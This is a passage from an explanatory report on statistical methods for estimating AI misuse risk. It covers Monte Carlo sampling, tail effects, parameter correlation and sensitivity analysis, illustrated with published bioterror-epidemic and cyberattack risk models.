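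Righetti gave his reviewers a similar warning about deaths. A lognormal with a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million has a mean of 2.7 million. Cutting it off at 10 million discards only one draw in twenty but lowers the mean to 1.7 million. He illustrated the opposite mistake, leaving out the worst case, with an invented epidemic that has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is about 1.05 million deaths (he prints 1.4 million), nearly all of it from the worst outcome. An analyst who considered only the likelier outcomes and fitted a lognormal to a range of 100,000 to 1 million would get a mean of about 0.4 million. He suggested estimating the worst case separately as a check, since a 10% chance of 10 million deaths already adds a million to the mean.

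The median is much less sensitive to these choices about the tail, which is a reason to publish it. But it is not the expected harm, and a reader who multiplies the median of 2,000 deaths by a value per life gets a figure several times lower than the average loss. Whether the median or the expected harm should guide a decision depends on what the decision-maker wants to achieve.

### How many draws are enough

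The sampling error of the mean is the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of draws. For a lognormal total with a spread of 240, the standard deviation is 3.9 times the mean, so 10,000 draws give an error of about 4% of the mean. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. With Righetti's 100,000 draws the error is about 1.2%, which is negligible compared with an interval that covers more than two orders of magnitude.

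The median converges faster than the mean, which depends on rare large values. At 10,000 draws, the median has an error of about 2% and the 95th percentile about 3.5%. With 100 draws, about five of them account for half of the mean, and a run that misses the largest values gives a mean that is too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. One test is to run the simulation several times with different random numbers and compare the means.

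Some uses need many more draws. Righetti ran 100 million to show how expected deaths change with the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, and a billion to show the joint effect of that rate and their attempt rate. He sorted the draws into bins by the values of these parameters, and each bin needs enough draws of its own.

More draws reduce only the error that the simulation adds, so the interval of 146 to 35,000 would be just as wide after a billion draws.

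### What point estimates leave out

Multiplying one best value for each parameter is simpler than carrying the ranges through, but the result can be hard to interpret. For the GovAI baseline, this gives the 3,800 expected deaths a year calculated earlier, which is neither the mean nor the median because it combines a mean death toll with a median attempt rate. Multiplying medians gives the median total if all the parameters are lognormal, and multiplying means gives the mean total if the parameters are independent.

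Even a correct mean can mislead when it is reported alone. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a clear example from astronomy. It examines why the absence of any sign of alien civilisations seems so puzzling. The puzzle usually starts from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people who use the equation put in a single value for each factor.

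"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simplified example in which nine factors are multiplied to give the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with all values equally likely. If each factor is set to its point estimate of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

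Sandberg and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each factor from its range, and 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average number of civilisations was 100, the same as with the point estimates, but a minority of crowded galaxies produced that average, and the median was only about 9. When several factors are low together, their product can fall to one in 200 billion or less, which makes an empty galaxy likely. The point estimates give the correct mean but understate the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

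The main model in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges that reflect current scientific knowledge. The mean is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, the median is 0.32, and the expected number is below one in 52% of the draws. The paper concludes that we should not be surprised to see no other civilisations. Drawing each factor at random from the values that earlier researchers had published gives a similar result, with a mean of 53 million, a median of 100, and 30% of the draws below one. Most of those researchers' own totals were above 100, so almost any one of them, taken at face value, would have made an empty galaxy look impossible.

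The effect is so large because Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life arises a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The ranges in misuse models cover two or three orders, and the mean of the GovAI total is about four times the median, not tens of millions of times. Even so, if the GovAI total is lognormal, there is about a 19% chance that the true average exceeds 10,000 deaths a year and a 31% chance that it is below 1,000. A government with a threshold at either level could not learn these probabilities from a single figure of 3,800.

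The astronomical model also shows how the lognormal approximation can fail. Sandberg and colleagues note that a product of many factors tends towards a lognormal, but their model multiplies only seven. One of these, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, is concentrated near 0 and near 1. As a result, the total has one group of draws around high values and a long tail of extremely low ones.

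The GovAI model has a similar factor, Righetti's estimate of a 40% chance that known virus designs could cause an epidemic at all. If the simulation drew a yes or no for this factor instead of including it in a smooth range for escalation, 60% of the draws would have zero expected deaths from known designs. The mean would stay the same, but the median would fall from 2,000 to zero.

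## Factors that rise and fall together

The square-root rule and the simulations described so far treat the parameters as independent, meaning that knowing one parameter's value would not help the analyst estimate the others. This assumption is often false for misuse. An AI system that makes success more likely may also lead more people to try, and a skilled attacker does better than an unskilled one at nearly every step.

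Several earlier methods for deciding which US infrastructure to protect from terrorism used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. Cox (2008) objects that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its components, and Brown and Cox repeat the objection in *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011).

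Suppose two sites each face a 10% chance of attack per year, with equal damage if an attack succeeds. Site A has guards half the time. Attacks there succeed 10% of the time when guards are present and 90% when they are away, or 50% on average. Site B has no guards but a strong fence, and attacks there succeed 70% of the time. Multiplying the chance of attack by the average chance of success gives a yearly risk of 5% for A and 7% for B. But if attackers watch site A and strike only when the guards are away, its risk is 9%, and it should get funding first.

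The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts a looser definition of risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Such a function can include dependence among the three, which multiplying their averages leaves out.

### Capability and intent

Righetti's model already links ability to attempt rate by splitting the population into three groups. In the model, biology PhDs are 20 times as likely as STEM graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to attempt an attack. If he had treated all 220 million people as one group, the average attempt rate would have been about 0.012 per million people a year. Multiplying that rate by the 97,500 capable people gives 0.0012 attempts a year, less than a sixth of the 0.0077 he gets by calculating the three groups separately.

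Righetti has several reasons for giving the PhDs a higher attempt rate. They are more aware that such an attack is possible, and the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher. Their higher chance of success may also encourage them. He contrasts someone who expects a 1% chance of success from a year's work with someone who expects a 20% chance from three months' work. The first would need a hundred years of work per expected success, and the second fifteen months.

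The same reasoning applies within each group, where the model still multiplies averages. If the most skilled PhDs are also the most willing, the estimate is too low. Success and severity could also be linked, in either direction. Skilled attackers might make deadlier viruses, a link Righetti suggests future work could model. Attackers might also choose whichever virus is easiest to make, so that more successes would mean milder epidemics, although he expects a deliberate attacker to avoid the mildest viruses.

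### GovAI's two-parameter experiment

Righetti varied the laboratory success rate and the attempt rate of STEM graduates, first separately and then together, to see how capability and intent combine.

| Change for STEM graduates | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | about 2,000 |
| Laboratory success rate rises to 10% | under 10,000 |
| Attempt rate rises to 1 per million a year | under 33,000 |
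| Both | over 100,000 |

The effects of the two changes multiply. With the success rate at ten times its central value and the attempt rate at 33 times, graduates make about 330 times as many capable attempts, or roughly one every two years. If the effects only added up, the total could not exceed 41,000 deaths, because the separate changes add at most 8,000 and 31,000 to the baseline.

This result comes from the multiplication alone, so it would hold even if the two parameters were independent. Dependence changes how often both are high. Both values in the experiment exceed the 95th percentiles of their baseline ranges, 4% and 0.3 per million. If the parameters are lognormal and independent, only about one draw in 24,000 exceeds both values. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, about one draw in 1,400 does.

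Righetti warns that a model that ignores these interactions could greatly underestimate the risk. He includes one by hand in scenario A, where graduates' success rate rises elevenfold and he doubles their attempt rate in response. With the other inputs at their central values, graduates alone then have about a 0.7% chance of causing an epidemic each year. If their attempt rate rose in proportion to their success rate, the chance would be 3.8%. He suggests that future work could replace his guess of a doubling with a formal sub-model linking the two rates.

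### How much a correlation adds

The derivation of the square-root rule contained a term, 2ab, that averages out to zero for independent quantities. If the quantities tend to be high together, the term stays positive on average, and the rule for two parameters becomes

W² = w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the log-widths and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms. A longer chain has one extra term for every pair of correlated parameters.

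For biology PhDs, the number of capable people has a log-width of 1.52 and the attempt rate has a log-width of 2. The two might be correlated because, if the work is easier than the analyst thinks, more people are capable of it and more of them would consider it worth trying. No one has measured this correlation, so the value used here, 0.5, is only an illustration. A correlation of 0.5 gives W² = 2.31 + 4 + 3.04 = 9.35, so W is 3.06 and the spread is about 1,140, compared with 320 under independence.

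Positive correlation also raises the mean. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, about 0.70 times the log-width w. Correlation between two factors adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the σ² of their product, so it multiplies the mean by e^(ρσ₁σ₂), or about e^(0.49ρw₁w₂). With ρ = 0.5, this multiplier is 2.1.

| Correlation | 90% interval for attempts per year | Spread | Mean attempts per year |
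|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0004–0.028 | 64 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0.0002–0.06 | 320 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001–0.12 | 1,140 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.00006–0.20 | 3,300 | 0.072 |

The median is 0.0034 in every row, so reporting only medians would hide the correlation. With a correlation of 1, the interval is the same as the one from multiplying the extremes. Including the chance of escalation and the number of deaths slightly weakens the effect of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 widens the spread of expected deaths from this group from 1,850 to about 5,000 and still doubles the mean.

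Correlation between groups has a different effect because the model adds the groups together. Some causes could move all three attempt rates at once. Righetti notes that terrorism comes in waves and that heavy media coverage of a new virus might prompt several attempts, although COVID-19 does not seem to have increased ISIS's or al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. Missing records could also make all three estimates too low. Public sources list about 0.3 ricin incidents a year in the US, while some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.

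If a shared cause made the three groups' attack rates always rise and fall together, the percentiles of the total would be the sums of the groups' percentiles. The median chance of an attempt would fall from the published 1% a year to about 0.5%. The interval would widen from 0.1% to 8% to 0.03% to 9%, making the ratio of its upper end to its lower end about four times as large. The mean would not change.

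### Ways to represent dependence

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that depends directly on it. If one cause affects several quantities, the analyst can add it as a node with an arrow to each of them, making it their common parent. The simulation draws a value for the parent first, then draws the others given that value.

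In the earlier example of a five-step cyberattack with a 50% chance of success at each step, 3.1% of attempts succeed. Suppose half the attempts come from skilled groups with a 70% chance at each step, and half from unskilled groups with a 30% chance. The average at each step is still 50%. But skilled groups complete all five steps 16.8% of the time and unskilled groups 0.2% of the time, so 8.5% of all attempts succeed and the annual loss is $85 million instead of $31 million.

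This method requires more estimates, because the analyst needs a probability for each step at each skill level. For ransomware against small firms, each expert in the SaferAI study already had to give 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues report that the process takes weeks or months. Adding a parent variable with two skill levels could double the number of estimates.

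**Conditional elicitation.** The analyst can instead ask experts for the probability of each step given success at all the earlier ones. Unskilled groups drop out at the earlier steps, so the correct answers in the example rise from 50% to 58%, 64%, 67% and 69%, and their product is again 8.5%. This method requires no extra numbers, but the questions are harder to answer. An expert who forgets the condition will answer 50% for every step, which gives a product of 3.1%.

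Righetti uses this method for his operational success rate, which is why the 50% in his text is higher than the roughly 20% he estimates for novices in general.

The SaferAI experts estimate the chance of success at each step given only success at the step before it. Murray and colleagues argue that this is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails as a whole. Their argument holds if the experts understand that an attacker at step four has passed steps one to three. Experts who considered only the previous step would answer 58% for each of the last four steps, and the product of all the steps would be 5.7%. The method also gives only the overall chance of success. Murray and colleagues note that their network cannot, for example, calculate the chance of success at one step given success at another.

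A copula links the percentiles of several parameters while leaving each parameter's own distribution unchanged. In the simulation of capable PhDs and their attempt rate, the analyst would draw z₁ from a bell curve for the first parameter. For the second, she would use 0.5 × z₁ plus 0.87 times a new draw, which produces a correlation of 0.5. Murray and colleagues suggest copulas when the analyst cannot identify a causal link.

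Righetti's model has 14 parameters (four for each group and two that all groups share), which makes 91 pairs. Modelers have to guess the correlation for each pair, because there are too few past attacks to estimate any of them from data. The guesses must also be consistent with each other. For example, if A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. The choice of copula also matters. The common Gaussian copula, used in this example, weakens the link between parameters at the extremes, where most of the expected harm may lie. Other copulas with the same correlation preserve that link.

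**Probability bounds.** An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can calculate the lowest and highest results that any dependence would allow. In the earlier example of two attack techniques that work 30% and 20% of the time, the 44% chance that at least one works assumes they are independent. Without that assumption, the chance is between 30% (the second works only when the first does) and 50% (they never work together). If an attack requires five steps with a 50% chance each, its chance of success is between 0% and 50%.

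Whatever the dependence between the number of capable PhDs and their attempt rate, the 90% interval for attempts lies between about 0.00003 and 0.43 a year, a roughly 15,000-fold range. Bounds this wide are often not useful as estimates. They are most helpful as a check, since a decision that would be the same at both ends does not depend on the correlation. Murray and colleagues say that methods that represent beliefs as intervals separate chance from ignorance cleanly but can require a lot of computation.

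### What the SaferAI models link

Murray and colleagues are inconsistent about common parents. In one passage of the methodology paper, they write that they add common parents to handle shared causes such as attacker skill, but in another they write that they left this method out of the cyber example for simplicity. The technical report describes only the benchmark scores as shared parents. A higher score changes many factors at once, which captures some of the dependence due to AI capability, but differences in attackers' skill enter only through the conditional estimates.

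A simulation can preserve the links within each expert's views by picking one expert at random in each draw and taking every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose eight experts think AI changes nothing, while a ninth thinks it triples each of the four main factors. Drawing one expert at a time gives no change in eight draws out of nine and an 81-fold increase in the other, for a mean multiplier of 9.9. Drawing each factor from a different random expert gives a mean of only 2.2, and most of that comes from combinations that no expert believes.

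Sampling by expert is therefore the better choice. It avoids a mean that is too low and a range that is too narrow, but it lets one outlier dominate. In this example, the ninth expert accounts for 91% of the mean, so if that expert is wrong, the estimate is far too high.

The method also has less variation to use in the eight scenarios that rely on a language model playing five experts than in those with human experts. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts' profiles may be too similar. An error that all five share will not widen the range.

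The models link the chance of success to the number of attackers only through the benchmark score. A higher score can raise both factors, because the experts considered whether AI would attract less sophisticated attackers. But when a draw gives an unusually high chance of success for a given score, the number of attackers stays the same. This probably makes both the mean and the range too small, although two effects work in the opposite direction. Newcomers may be less skilled than established groups, which would lower the average chance of success as their number grew, and victims who faced more attacks might spend more on defence.

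If the missing correlation is positive, leaving it out probably lowers the estimated uplift as well. Suppose the number of attackers and the chance of success each have a log-width of 1 in the baseline and 2 with advanced AI, with a true correlation of 0.5 in both cases. Ignoring the correlation makes the baseline mean too low by a factor of 1.3 and the mean with AI too low by a factor of 2.7, so the ratio between them is about half of what it should be. These widths are invented, but Murray and colleagues found that the uncertainty in total risk grew with AI capability in almost every scenario.

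## Measuring which parameters drive the range

Once an analyst has a range for the total, she can use sensitivity analysis to find which parameters cause its width. She can then look for more evidence on the parameters that matter most, or simplify the model by fixing the ones that hardly matter at a single value. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) notes that economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean uncertainty analysis.

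Righetti's biology PhDs, with their range of 16 to 30,000 expected deaths a year, make a convenient example because their chain is short.

### Changing one parameter at a time

The simulation-free check that takes the least computation is to move each parameter in turn to the low end of its range and then to the high end, while holding the others at their central values. A model with k parameters needs 2k + 1 runs, including one with every parameter at its central value. That is nine runs for the PhD chain and 29 for the 14 parameters of Righetti's full model. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, so the chart looks like a funnel.

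| Parameter | 90% interval | Expected deaths at the low and high end |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate, per million per year | 0.03–3 | 69–6,900 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 69–6,900 |
| Capable PhDs | 2,000–66,000 | 120–4,000 |
| Chance of escalation | 10–40% | 345–1,380 |

Each bar shows how far one parameter could move the total by itself. No bar comes near 30,000, because a total that high requires several parameters to be high together.

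Saltelli and colleagues consider varying one parameter at a time perfunctory unless the modeller has proved that the model is linear, and they find the method in many highly cited papers. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* presents their main argument, which is geometric. If the ranges of three parameters form the sides of a cube, with the central values in the middle, moving one parameter to the end of its range reaches the centre of a face but never a corner. All the points the method tries lie on or inside the sphere that just fits in the cube, which fills about half of the cube's volume. With ten parameters, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the volume, so the method leaves nearly all the possible combinations unexplored. With Righetti's 14 parameters, the sphere fills about 0.004%.

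Varying one parameter at a time works well when a model only multiplies factors together. The logarithm of a product is linear in the logarithms of its factors, so doubling the attempt rate doubles the total whatever the other values are, and a tornado chart ranks the parameters correctly. The method can mislead when a model adds groups together or contains alternative routes. Suppose two AI systems are equally useful to attackers. Blocking misuse of either one changes nothing, because attackers switch to the other, but blocking both removes the uplift. A chart that starts with both systems open gives each safeguard a bar of zero length. Saltelli (2016) warns in a summary for general readers that the method can miss important factors completely in this way.

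Modellers have reasons for varying one parameter at a time. If only one parameter changed, it must have caused the change in the output, and a model is less likely to crash near its central values. Saltelli and colleagues also cite the economist Edward Leamer for a less respectable reason, that varying everything at once may produce a wider range than the client wants.

### Scatterplots and rank correlation

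A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the parameters at once, so an analyst who has saved its draws can study sensitivity without running the model again. She can plot the total against one parameter, with a dot for each draw. If the parameter matters, the dots form a sloping or curved cloud instead of a shapeless one.

Rank correlation summarizes the plot as a single number between −1 and 1. The analyst replaces each value with its position in the sorted list and calculates the correlation between the two sets of positions. Because only the order of the values matters, a few very large totals cannot dominate the result. For the PhD chain, the rank correlation is 0.59 for both the attempt rate and the number of deaths, 0.45 for the number of capable people and 0.18 for the chance of escalation. With 1,000 draws the sampling error is about 0.03, so even the weakest of these correlations is clearly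 different from zero.

Rank correlation misses relationships that change direction. If a ransomware group demands too little, it earns little, and if it demands too much, few victims pay. Losses therefore peak at a moderate demand, and the correlation between the two may be near zero even though the size of the demand strongly affects losses. A scatterplot would show the peak. Neither the plot nor the correlation shows whether a parameter acts alone or in combination with others.

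### Log-variance shares

For a product of independent lognormals, each parameter's share of the variance of the product's logarithm is its squared log-width divided by the sum of all the squared log-widths. This follows from the square-root rule and requires no model runs.

| Parameter | Log-width | Squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable PhDs | 1.52 | 2.31 | 22% |
| Attempt rate | 2.00 | 4.00 | 37.5% |
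| Chance of escalation | 0.60 | 0.36 | 3% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.00 | 4.00 | 37.5% |
| Total | 3.27 | 10.67 | 100% |

The attempt rate's log-width is about three times that of the chance of escalation, but its share of the variance is eleven times as large. Knowing the chance of escalation exactly would reduce the spread of the interval for expected deaths from about 1,850 to 1,620, while knowing the attempt rate exactly would reduce it to about 380. Righetti, who reports no shares, likewise attributes his wide intervals to the attempt rate among biology PhDs and the tail of epidemic severity.

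The shares also add up within a group. For example, the 22% for capable PhDs consists of roughly 10% for the number of people, 10% for the laboratory success rate and 2% for the operational success rate.

Like the square-root rule, the shares are exact only for a single chain, not for a model that adds several groups. They also describe only the logarithm of harm, so they may not be the right measure for a government that wants to know what drives the number of deaths.

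### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', apply the idea of variance shares to any output of any model with independent inputs. They come in two versions. Y denotes the output, X one parameter, V a variance and E an average.

The first-order index of a parameter X is V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y), where Y is the model's output. To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes X at some value, averages the output over everything else, and measures how much this average varies as X changes. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (*Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, 2022) explain the index as the fraction by which the output's variance would shrink, on average, if X were fixed.

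The total index of a parameter X is E(V(Y | everything except X)) / V(Y), the fraction of the variance in the model's output Y that would remain, on average, if the modeler knew every other parameter exactly.

Suppose a group makes either one or three attacks a year, and each attack costs either $1 million or $3 million, with all four combinations equally likely. The yearly loss in millions of dollars is 1, 3, 3 or 9, which has a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. The average loss is 2 if the group makes one attack and 6 if it makes three. These two averages have a variance of 4, so the first-order index of the number of attacks is 4/9, or 44%. The index of the cost per attack is the same. The remaining 11% comes from the interaction between the two parameters, because a higher cost per attack adds more to the yearly loss when there are three attacks. The total index of each parameter includes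 this interaction and is therefore 56%.

With three parameters, the full decomposition of the variance is

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃

and the total index of the first parameter is the sum of the terms that contain it, S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. A model with k parameters has 2ᵏ − 1 terms, or 16,383 for Righetti's 14, so analysts usually calculate only the first-order and total index of each parameter. A gap between the two shows that the parameter interacts with others, although not with which ones.

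An analyst can estimate first-order indices from an ordinary simulation. She sorts the draws by the parameter, smooths the scatterplot into a curve of local averages, and divides the variance of the curve by the variance of the output. The total index requires pairs of runs that differ in only one parameter. Lo Piano and colleagues describe a recipe, to which the last step here adds the first-order index:

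1. Draw two separate tables of random parameter values, A and B, each with N rows and one column per parameter.
2. For each parameter, make a copy of A and replace that parameter's column with the one from B.
3. Run the model on every row of A and of every copy. This takes N(k + 1) runs.
4. Subtract each result for the copy from the result for the same row of A, square the differences, and take half of their average. The two rows differ only in one parameter, so this is the variance that the parameter causes while the others stay fixed. Dividing by the variance of the results from A gives the total index.
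5. Run the model on B as well, which takes N more runs. A row of B and the same row of the copy share only the parameter in question. Half of their average squared difference is therefore the variance that remains once the analyst knows that parameter. Subtracting it from the total variance, and dividing the result by the total variance, gives the first-order index.

Steps 4 and 5 divide by two because the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the distribution's variance. With 14 parameters and 10,000 rows, the recipe takes 160,000 runs. This takes a few seconds for a chain of multiplications but can be impractical for a slow simulation. Lo Piano and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by replacing ordinary random numbers with sequences that cover the parameter space more evenly.

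When the output is the logarithm of harm from biology PhDs, each parameter's first-order and total indices both equal its share of the log-variance, because the parameters' logarithms add without interacting. This equality no longer holds when the output is expected deaths.

| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Capable PhDs | 1.1% | 68% |
| Attempt rate | 3.3% | 86% |
| Chance of escalation | 0.1% | 16% |
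| Deaths in an epidemic | 3.3% | 86% |

The first-order indices add up to only 8%. The other 92% of the variance comes from interactions, because expected deaths are extreme only when several parameters are high together. The attempt rate has a total index of 86%, meaning that on average 86% of the variance would remain if every other parameter were known. The first-order indices alone could make the parameters look much less important than they are.

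The first-order index is suited to finding parameters worth researching, which Saltelli and colleagues call factor prioritisation. Finding parameters that an analyst can safely fix, which they call factor fixing, requires the total index. The chance of escalation has a first-order index of almost zero, but fixing it would still remove 16% of the variance of expected deaths.

Both indices are averages, so a particular finding can increase the variance. If researchers discovered that the attempt rate among biology PhDs was 3 per million a year, the top of its range, the variance of expected deaths would nearly double.

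The figures in the table come from the formulas for lognormals, under which the total Sobol index is very nearly 1 − e^(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the parameter's natural logarithm. Simulation would be a poor way to get them, because the variance of expected deaths depends so heavily on very rare draws that estimating it to within 10% would take about 120 billion draws. The same estimate for the logarithm of harm would take only a few thousand. With a range this wide, Sobol indices of raw harm are useful mainly when a formula exists or the analyst caps the worst cases.

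### Moment-independent measures

Variance is a poor summary of a distribution with a long tail. Moment-independent measures compare whole distributions instead. The analyst measures the distance between the distribution of the model's output across all draws and its distribution across only those draws in which one parameter is close to a given value. She repeats this across the parameter's range and averages the distances.

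One such distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. About 65% of all draws for biology PhDs lie below 1,700 expected deaths a year, but only 22% do when the attempt rate is at its 95th percentile, a gap of 43 percentage points. The same comparison for the chance of escalation gives a gap of 12 points.

Taking logarithms leaves these gaps unchanged, so the measure ranks the inputs the same way for harm and for its logarithm. Saltelli and colleagues say both moment-independent measures and variance-based indices meet their criteria for a good sensitivity measure. The criteria include accounting for the range and shape of each input's distribution, varying all the inputs together, and working for any model.

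The analyst can reuse a single simulation, but it needs tens of thousands of draws so that each slice of the parameter's range contains enough of them to trace a curve. The measure does not show the direction of a parameter's effect or separate that effect from the parameter's interactions with others. It can also miss a parameter that changes only the worst cases, because the largest gap usually occurs near the middle of the distribution.

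### The ranking depends on the output

The four lognormal factors of the PhD chain rank in the same order on every output, with the attempt rate and deaths tied for first, followed by the number of capable people and the chance of escalation. A factor with a differently shaped distribution can change the order.

Righetti's 40% chance that known virus designs could cause an epidemic at all is such a factor if the simulation draws a yes or no for it. This example holds the rest of the escalation estimate fixed. A no cuts the chance of escalation to a thousandth of its value instead of to zero, because zero has no logarithm. The table compares the parameters on four outputs. The attempt rate and deaths share a column because their results are identical.

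| Output | Suitable design exists (yes or no) | Attempt rate; deaths (each) | Capable PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of expected deaths: share of variance | 69% | 12% | 7% |
| Expected deaths: total index | 60% | 86% | 68% |
| 95th percentile of expected deaths, with the parameter at its low and high value | 56–56,000 | 1,000–104,000 | 2,300–77,000 |
| Whether expected deaths exceed 10,000 a year: total index | 65% | 55% | 41% |

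The yes-or-no parameter ranks as the most influential when the output is the logarithm of deaths or whether deaths exceed the threshold, but as the least influential when the output is expected deaths. It changes the 95th percentile by the fewest deaths, although by the largest ratio.

The yes-or-no parameter accounts for the largest share of the variance in the logarithm of deaths because a "no" cuts deaths by a factor of a thousand, which is more than the full range of any other parameter. That factor is arbitrary. With a factor of a million, the parameter's share would be 90%, and with a factor of ten it would be 20%, but the average number of deaths would hardly differ between a factor of a thousand and a factor of a million.

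Nearly all the variance in expected deaths comes from very high draws. A yes answer raises harm to only 2.5 times its average, while the attempt rate is 3.8 times its mean at the 95th percentile and can go higher. For the chance of exceeding 10,000 deaths, the yes-or-no question is the most important parameter because a no practically rules out exceeding that threshold. The chance is 19% after a yes and about 7.6% overall.

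The analyst therefore has to choose the output before the method, and should base that choice on the decision at hand. A government with a limit on acceptable risk needs the output in the last row, while one that compares average losses with the cost of prevention needs the output in the second. Murray and colleagues suggest asking which parameter's uncertainty most affects the upper bound of the risk, which corresponds to the third row.

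### Influential, uncertain, or changed by AI

A parameter can matter because a small change in it has a large effect on the output, because its value is uncertain, or because an AI system would change it substantially. In a pure product, all the parameters are equally influential in the first sense, since raising any of them by 10% raises harm by 10%. The differences in their log-variance shares therefore come entirely from how wide each parameter's range is. How much an AI system would change a parameter is a separate question.

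| Parameter for biology PhDs | Log-variance share | Change in scenario A | Change in scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10% | none | none |
| Laboratory success rate | 10% | doubles | doubles |
| Operational success rate | 2% | none | none |
| Attempt rate | 37.5% | none | none |
| Chance of escalation | 3% | none | rises by half |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 37.5% | none | quadruples |

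The attempt rate is one of the two most uncertain parameters, but neither of Righetti's AI scenarios changes it for this group. The chance of escalation contributes almost nothing to the width of the baseline range, but it rises by half in scenario B. An analyst who used each parameter's share of that width to decide which AI capabilities to test would therefore choose the wrong ones.

For the same reason, a ranking of parameters for total risk may not hold for uplift. In scenario A, AI doubles the expected deaths caused by biology PhDs, whatever their attempt rate. If the output is the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, the attempt rate and the death toll cancel out, and only the uncertainty about the doubling remains. If the output is the number of additional deaths, the uncertainty about the attempt rate and the death toll still matters. The increase equals the baseline, so it has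 the same median and interval.

Murray and colleagues do not ask experts to estimate uplift for any step of a cyberattack that already succeeds more than 85% of the time. AI assistance could raise such a step's success rate by at most 18%. This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but the cutoff is based on how much AI can change the parameter and does not account for how uncertain the parameter is. Murray and colleagues also apply the cutoff to each step separately. If an attack has three steps that each succeed 85% of the time, AI assistance could raise the chance of completing all three by up to 63%.

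### Common errors

Many mistakes begin with the input ranges. Some analysts vary every parameter by the same percentage, such as 10% either way. In a model that multiplies its parameters, this gives every parameter a bar of the same length, so the chart doesn't show which ones are most uncertain. It is harder to notice when the ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty. Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic includes chance as well as ignorance. If the analyst uses only the disagreement between sources about the average toll, roughly 0.4 to 4.5 million, the share of uncertainty attributed to deaths falls from 37.5% to 14%, and the share for the attempt rate rises to about 51%. Neither range is wrong, but comparing one parameter's chance variation with another's ignorance produces a ranking that mixes the two. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether a modeller has inflated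 or deflated any ranges, since this can make the result more convenient for the modeller.

A range can also be too narrow because nobody doubted the value, and no sensitivity method can detect that the true value lies outside it. In a set of lecture slides, Saltelli describes a safety model for Yucca Mountain, a planned US repository for radioactive waste. The model combined 286 sub-models and assumed that water would seep through the rock very slowly. Later evidence suggested that the rock's permeability might be four orders of magnitude higher than assumed.

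Another error is to dismiss a parameter because its best guess is small. At Righetti's central values, people with neither a biology PhD nor a STEM degree make only about 3% of capable attempts. But they could make as many as 0.3 attempts per million people a year, 30 times the best guess. At that rate, the group's 26,000 capable people would make 0.0078 attempts a year, as many as all three groups together make in the central case.

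Rankings that ignore interactions also mislead, as the first-order indices for expected deaths showed. Correlated parameters cause a related problem, because the variance decomposition assumes independence. If the number of capable PhDs and their attempt rate have a correlation of 0.5, 22% of the variance of the logarithm comes from that correlation and cannot be assigned to either parameter alone. Learning one would also provide information about the other, so the first-order indices would add up to 134%. The analyst can avoid the problem by treating the two as a single group, which then accounts for about 68% of the variance.

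## What drives the range in published models

Published models of AI misuse rarely come with a formal sensitivity analysis. Murray and colleagues calculated a moment-independent sensitivity measure for their nine cyber models. Righetti varied only one or two parameters of his epidemic model at a time, as a basis for fuller analyses in future. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) model malicious programs that spread between machines by themselves. They break down the median loss by type of attacker, but do not break down the width of the range by parameter. The published intervals for the epidemic and worm models allow a rough calculation of what drives the width of their ranges.

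### Attempts and deaths in the epidemic model

Righetti attributes his wide results to uncertainty about how often biology PhDs attempt attacks and how severe an epidemic would be. This explanation fits both the PhD chain and the full model. The chance of an attack by any of the three groups ranges from 0.1% to 8% a year, an 80-fold spread, compared with 4-fold for escalation and 100-fold for deaths. If these three factors are independent and lognormal, deaths contribute about 50% of the log-variance, the chance of an attack about 45%, and escalation less than 5%.

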